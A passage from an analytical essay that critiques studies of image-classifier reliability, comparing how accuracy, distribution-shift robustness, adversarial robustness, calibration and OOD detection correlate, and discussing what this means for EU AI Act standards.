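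| Corso's summary | iWildCam | The best models improved on all five metrics |

Some of these differences arise because Corso's summary describes only the best models on one task. Typical models could still have lost some ID accuracy. But the claim in the CSET article is too broad, because it omits the drop in adversarial robustness on Camelyon17, which Corso et al. give as the main reason fine-tuning raised the HR score less on that task.

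Corso and colleagues suggest that large pre-trained models are easier to attack because they have so many adjustable parameters. Image size may also contribute. The Camelyon17 baselines used patches of 96 × 96 pixels, which they enlarged to 224 × 224 for fine-tuning. If the attack acts on the enlarged image, it can change more than five times as many pixels, each by up to 3/255.

The CSET article also says that pre-training on images paired with text gave the best results, whereas the paper singles out MAE, which uses images alone, for DS robustness. The article describes the baselines as "randomly initialized", which is true only of the Camelyon17 baseline. Koh and colleagues started their iWildCam and FMoW baselines from models already trained on ImageNet.

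Corso et al. consider it notable that even supervised pre-training on ImageNet brought significant benefits on every task, but it cannot explain the fine-tuned models' gains on iWildCam and FMoW, where the baselines had the same kind of pre-training. Those gains must come from something else, such as newer architectures, the fixed layers, different training settings or the larger number of models to choose from. Camelyon17 is the only task where the study compares pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, and even there the architecture and image size also changed.

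## Do the properties trade off? The 2023 result and later tests

Ensembles and fine-tuning raised several scores at once, but this doesn't show how the properties relate among models built with the same technique. A developer could get both calibration and robustness by selecting for one if the best-calibrated of these models were also the most robust, but would have to choose between them if it were the least robust.

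### Correlations within a technique

Corso and colleagues sorted their models into seven groups: baselines, data augmentation, adversarial training, ensembles, fine-tuning, unlabelled data, and loss functions that use subgroup labels. They subtracted each group's average from its models' scores, pooled the results across groups, and correlated every pair of properties on each task.

The subtraction can greatly change R², the share of variation in one score that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. Suppose three baselines have DS robustness of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82 and calibration scores of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.60. Three fine-tuned models follow the same pattern but score 0.10 higher on robustness and 0.20 higher on calibration. Across all six models, R² is 0.89, because fine-tuning raised both scores. After the subtraction it is 0, because within each group the more robust models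 are no better calibrated. A technique can therefore improve several properties together even when correlations calculated this way are low.

The table gives R² for all models, with the value for fine-tuned models alone in brackets.

| Pair of properties | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy, DS robustness | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.00) |
| ID accuracy, adversarial robustness | 0.15 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.01) |
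| ID accuracy, calibration | 0.02 (0.08) | 0.06 (0.14) | 0.37 (0.06) |
| ID accuracy, OOD detection | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.21 (0.24) | 0.04 (0.17) |
| DS robustness, adversarial robustness | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.13) | 0.01 (0.05) |
| DS robustness, calibration | 0.32 (0.57) | 0.20 (0.42) | 0.26 (0.78) |
| DS robustness, OOD detection | 0.00 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.18) | 0.05 (0.24) |
| Adversarial robustness, calibration | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.06 (0.00) |
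| Adversarial robustness, OOD detection | 0.12 (0.13) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Calibration, OOD detection | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.42) | 0.11 (0.29) |

Of the 30 R² values for all models, 24 are below 0.2, and Corso and colleagues conclude that there is "almost no intrinsic correlation" between the properties. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is not negligible but is little help in choosing a model, because knowing one score would narrow the likely range of the other by only about 11% (1 − √0.8).

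DS robustness and calibration are the clearest exception. They rise together on all three tasks, more strongly among the fine-tuned models. The team suggests a connection with earlier work linking a model's confidence to its accuracy on shifted data. But part of the relationship is probably built into the scores, because three of the four datasets in the calibration score are the shifted ones. For example, suppose a model is 80% accurate on ordinary images and always 80% confident. If its accuracy is 70% on every shifted dataset, its DS robustness is 0.875 and its calibration score is 0.85. If its accuracy on them is 60% instead, the two scores fall to 0.75 and 0.70, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

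The classic trade-off is between ID accuracy and adversarial robustness, but the two have only a weak negative correlation here. The correlation practically vanishes among fine-tuned models, so it must come mostly from other groups. Adversarial training is a likely source, since the team varied the strength of the attacks used in training, and stronger attacks may raise robustness more but also lower accuracy more.

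### Why the correlations may be too low

Both robustness scores are divided by ID accuracy, which removes the known relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. A model with 70% ID accuracy and 56% accuracy on shifted data scores 0.8, as does a model with 80% and 64%. Corso and colleagues saw a clear linear relationship between the raw accuracies on iWildCam and FMoW, but the R² between ID accuracy and DS robustness is only 0.02 and 0.03. ID accuracy can therefore predict how accurate a model will be on shifted data without predicting what share of its accuracy it will keep. A hospital adopting a tumour classifier would usually care more about how accurate it will be on shifted data.

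The shared denominator can also make a trade-off look worse than it is, because a gain in ID accuracy alone lowers a model's adversarial robustness score.

Random error weakens correlations too. With 128 attacked images per model, an adversarial robustness score can easily have a standard error of 0.05. If the true scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, half of the measured variance is noise, and a true R² of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. R² is below 0.2 in all 12 comparisons that involve adversarial robustness, but it is 0.2 or more in six of the other 18. "Largely independent" therefore fits the other four properties less well than the overall count suggests.

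The correlations also depend on the range of models tested. If every model in a group fails nearly every attack, their adversarial scores barely differ and cannot correlate strongly with anything. Corso et al. similarly note that better or worse models than theirs might show different relationships.

These problems also weaken the case for underspecification, because noise and a narrow range would produce low correlations even if the training task did determine how a model behaves elsewhere. A more direct test is to compare models that perform similarly on the ordinary test. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* compares models of similar ImageNet accuracy and reports differences in their calibration, the types of mistakes they make and how well they transfer to other tasks. Those models differ in design and training, so the comparison shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the other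 properties, but not that one training procedure can lead to very different models. The Camelyon17 baselines are better evidence for that, because their accuracy at the test hospital varied widely with the random seed alone.

### A larger study with a different answer

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) found that most desirable properties improve together. They scored 326 publicly available models on ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes. Five of their nine dimensions are accuracy, calibration error, adversarial robustness and two kinds of DS robustness: one for corrupted images and one, which they call out-of-domain robustness, for sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style. The other four are how evenly a model performs across classes, whether it relies on the object or the background, whether it relies on shape or texture, and how many parameters it has. They left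 out OOD detection because the result depends on which detector a user attaches to the model.

Like the Stanford team, they divided each robustness measure by ordinary accuracy, but they correlated the models' ranks across the whole collection without subtracting group averages. Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.44, whereas a trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Calibration was the main exception to the general pattern. More accurate models tended to have slightly lower calibration error (−0.12), but models with better out-of-domain robustness tended to have higher error (0.25).

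Hesse and colleagues also compared matched sets of models to measure the effects of particular changes. The table shows some of these comparisons, each against standard supervised training. They calculate calibration error by combining the ECE with a second measure, so their values are not comparable with the ECEs in the 2023 paper.

| Change (models per set) | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-domain robustness | Calibration error |
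|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (11) | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
| Pre-training without labels, then training only the last layer (13) | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Pre-training without labels, then training all layers (25) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Larger training set, Transformers (16) | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
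| A1, a recipe with 600 passes through the data (19) | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
| Vision-language models (24) | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Each of these changes made at least one of the four measures worse, although some of the differences, such as the higher calibration error after training all layers, could be due to chance. Trade-offs are not inevitable, though, since a larger training set made none of the four measures worse for convolutional networks (CNNs), an older design than Transformers.

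Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 points, yet across the whole collection, more accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks. Both results can hold because adversarially trained models are a small minority. Most of the variation is among the other models, and some newer methods raised both accuracy and robustness. The overall correlation therefore depends on which models people happened to publish, and it poorly predicts what will happen when a developer changes how a model is trained.

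The choice of models probably also explains the calibration result. Vision-language models, which match images with text, had the best out-of-domain robustness in the table and by far the worst calibration, so including them makes robustness and calibration error rise together. Among CNNs trained on the larger dataset, the relationship was strongly negative, as in the Stanford results, but not statistically significant. Unlike the Stanford team, Hesse and colleagues also computed calibration error only on ordinary images.

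Other relationships changed sign between subgroups. CNNs that were more robust to adversarial attacks tended to be less robust to corrupted images and changes of style. The relationship was positive among Transformers and not significant in the full collection. The negative relationship appeared only in CNNs trained on the smaller dataset. The A1 recipe may be partly responsible, because it raised adversarial robustness but cut corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06, and many of the models trained with it are among these CNNs.

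Hesse and colleagues checked whether the choice of models could also explain conflicts with earlier studies. When they used models similar to those in each earlier study, they reproduced three of the four results they examined. In one set of models, adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.65 with corruption robustness, but this relationship was absent from the full collection. In another, adversarially trained versions of three older networks had an average ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.27 for the standard versions, whereas adversarial training tended to worsen calibration in the broader comparison.

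Pooling across techniques probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2023 paper, but nobody has shown this directly. Hesse and colleagues split their models by architecture and training data, not by technique. They published their scores, so others could subtract the group averages and see which correlations remain. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because a correlation of 0.44 gives an R² of about 0.19, which the Stanford team would have counted as weak.

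The positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness is also weak evidence about security, because it was measured with two fairly simple attacks. Under AutoAttack, the stronger set that the Stanford team used, average adversarial robustness falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The A1 models drop from 0.47 to 0.05, and pre-training followed by training all layers no longer has any advantage. The statistically significant correlations remain, but they are based on ranks, which don't reflect the size of a difference. A model that keeps 5% of its accuracy under attack ranks above one that keeps 3%, though neither would be much use against an attacker.

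### From correlations to regulation

In the article on CSET's website, the Stanford team infers from the low correlations that developers may be able to improve unrelated properties one at a time without harming the others and, with a complete set of metrics, improve them all. But the team also warns that improving measured properties might not affect unmeasured ones, including real-world performance. It therefore argues against a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability, and says requirements should depend on which properties matter for each use.

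The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Low correlations within a technique don't show that two techniques will work well together. Temperature scaling combines easily with others, but adversarial training often reduces accuracy. Even techniques that combine well can interact. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports the best calibration from ensembles of fine-tuned models, which supports combining ensembling with fine-tuning. But calibrating the models before ensembling them worked better under shift than calibrating the finished ensemble. Exposing ensembles to OOD images also worsened the trade-off between calibration on ordinary data and on shifted data.

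The second conclusion is more plausible, but the correlations only weakly support it. Five properties are a small sample from which to infer how a sixth will behave. Also, a developer who wants a better model will often change the technique, and the subtraction removes the effect of that change. The results for individual techniques are more useful. On Camelyon17, fine-tuning sharply lowered adversarial robustness while typically raising the other four scores, so a developer who hadn't measured adversarial robustness would have missed the drop. On iWildCam, a developer who saw DS robustness and calibration improve would have been right to expect better OOD detection. An unmeasured property can therefore improve, stay the same or get worse, and it is too optimistic to assume that it will generally be unaffected.

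The advice against relying on a single test holds whichever study is right about the correlations. If accuracy and adversarial robustness have a correlation of 0.44, knowing a model's accuracy narrows the likely range of its robustness by only about 10%. Even at the highest R² in the 2023 paper, 0.78 for DS robustness and calibration among fine-tuned Camelyon17 models, knowing one property narrows the likely range of the other by about half.

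Different tests of the same property can also favour different models. Hesse and colleagues rank models with a score called QUBA, which expresses each result as a number of standard deviations from the average model and takes a weighted average. None of the top five models was adversarially trained when the ranking used simpler attacks, but all five were when it used AutoAttack. Adversarial robustness has only one eighteenth of the total weight, but because nearly all models fail under AutoAttack, one that scores 0.72 is about 23 standard deviations above the average. That result alone adds about 1.3 points to the model's QUBA score, and the highest score is 1.45. A regulator who specified "adversarial robustness" without naming the attack and the scale would leave much of the outcome undecided.

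When the team wrote its article, work on standards for the EU's AI Act had not begun. The Act is now law, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It classes attacks with manipulated inputs under cybersecurity and errors and faults under robustness, which fits the team's advice to keep the properties separate. But it sets no numerical thresholds and does not mention calibration. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, but by 2025 they were behind schedule. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
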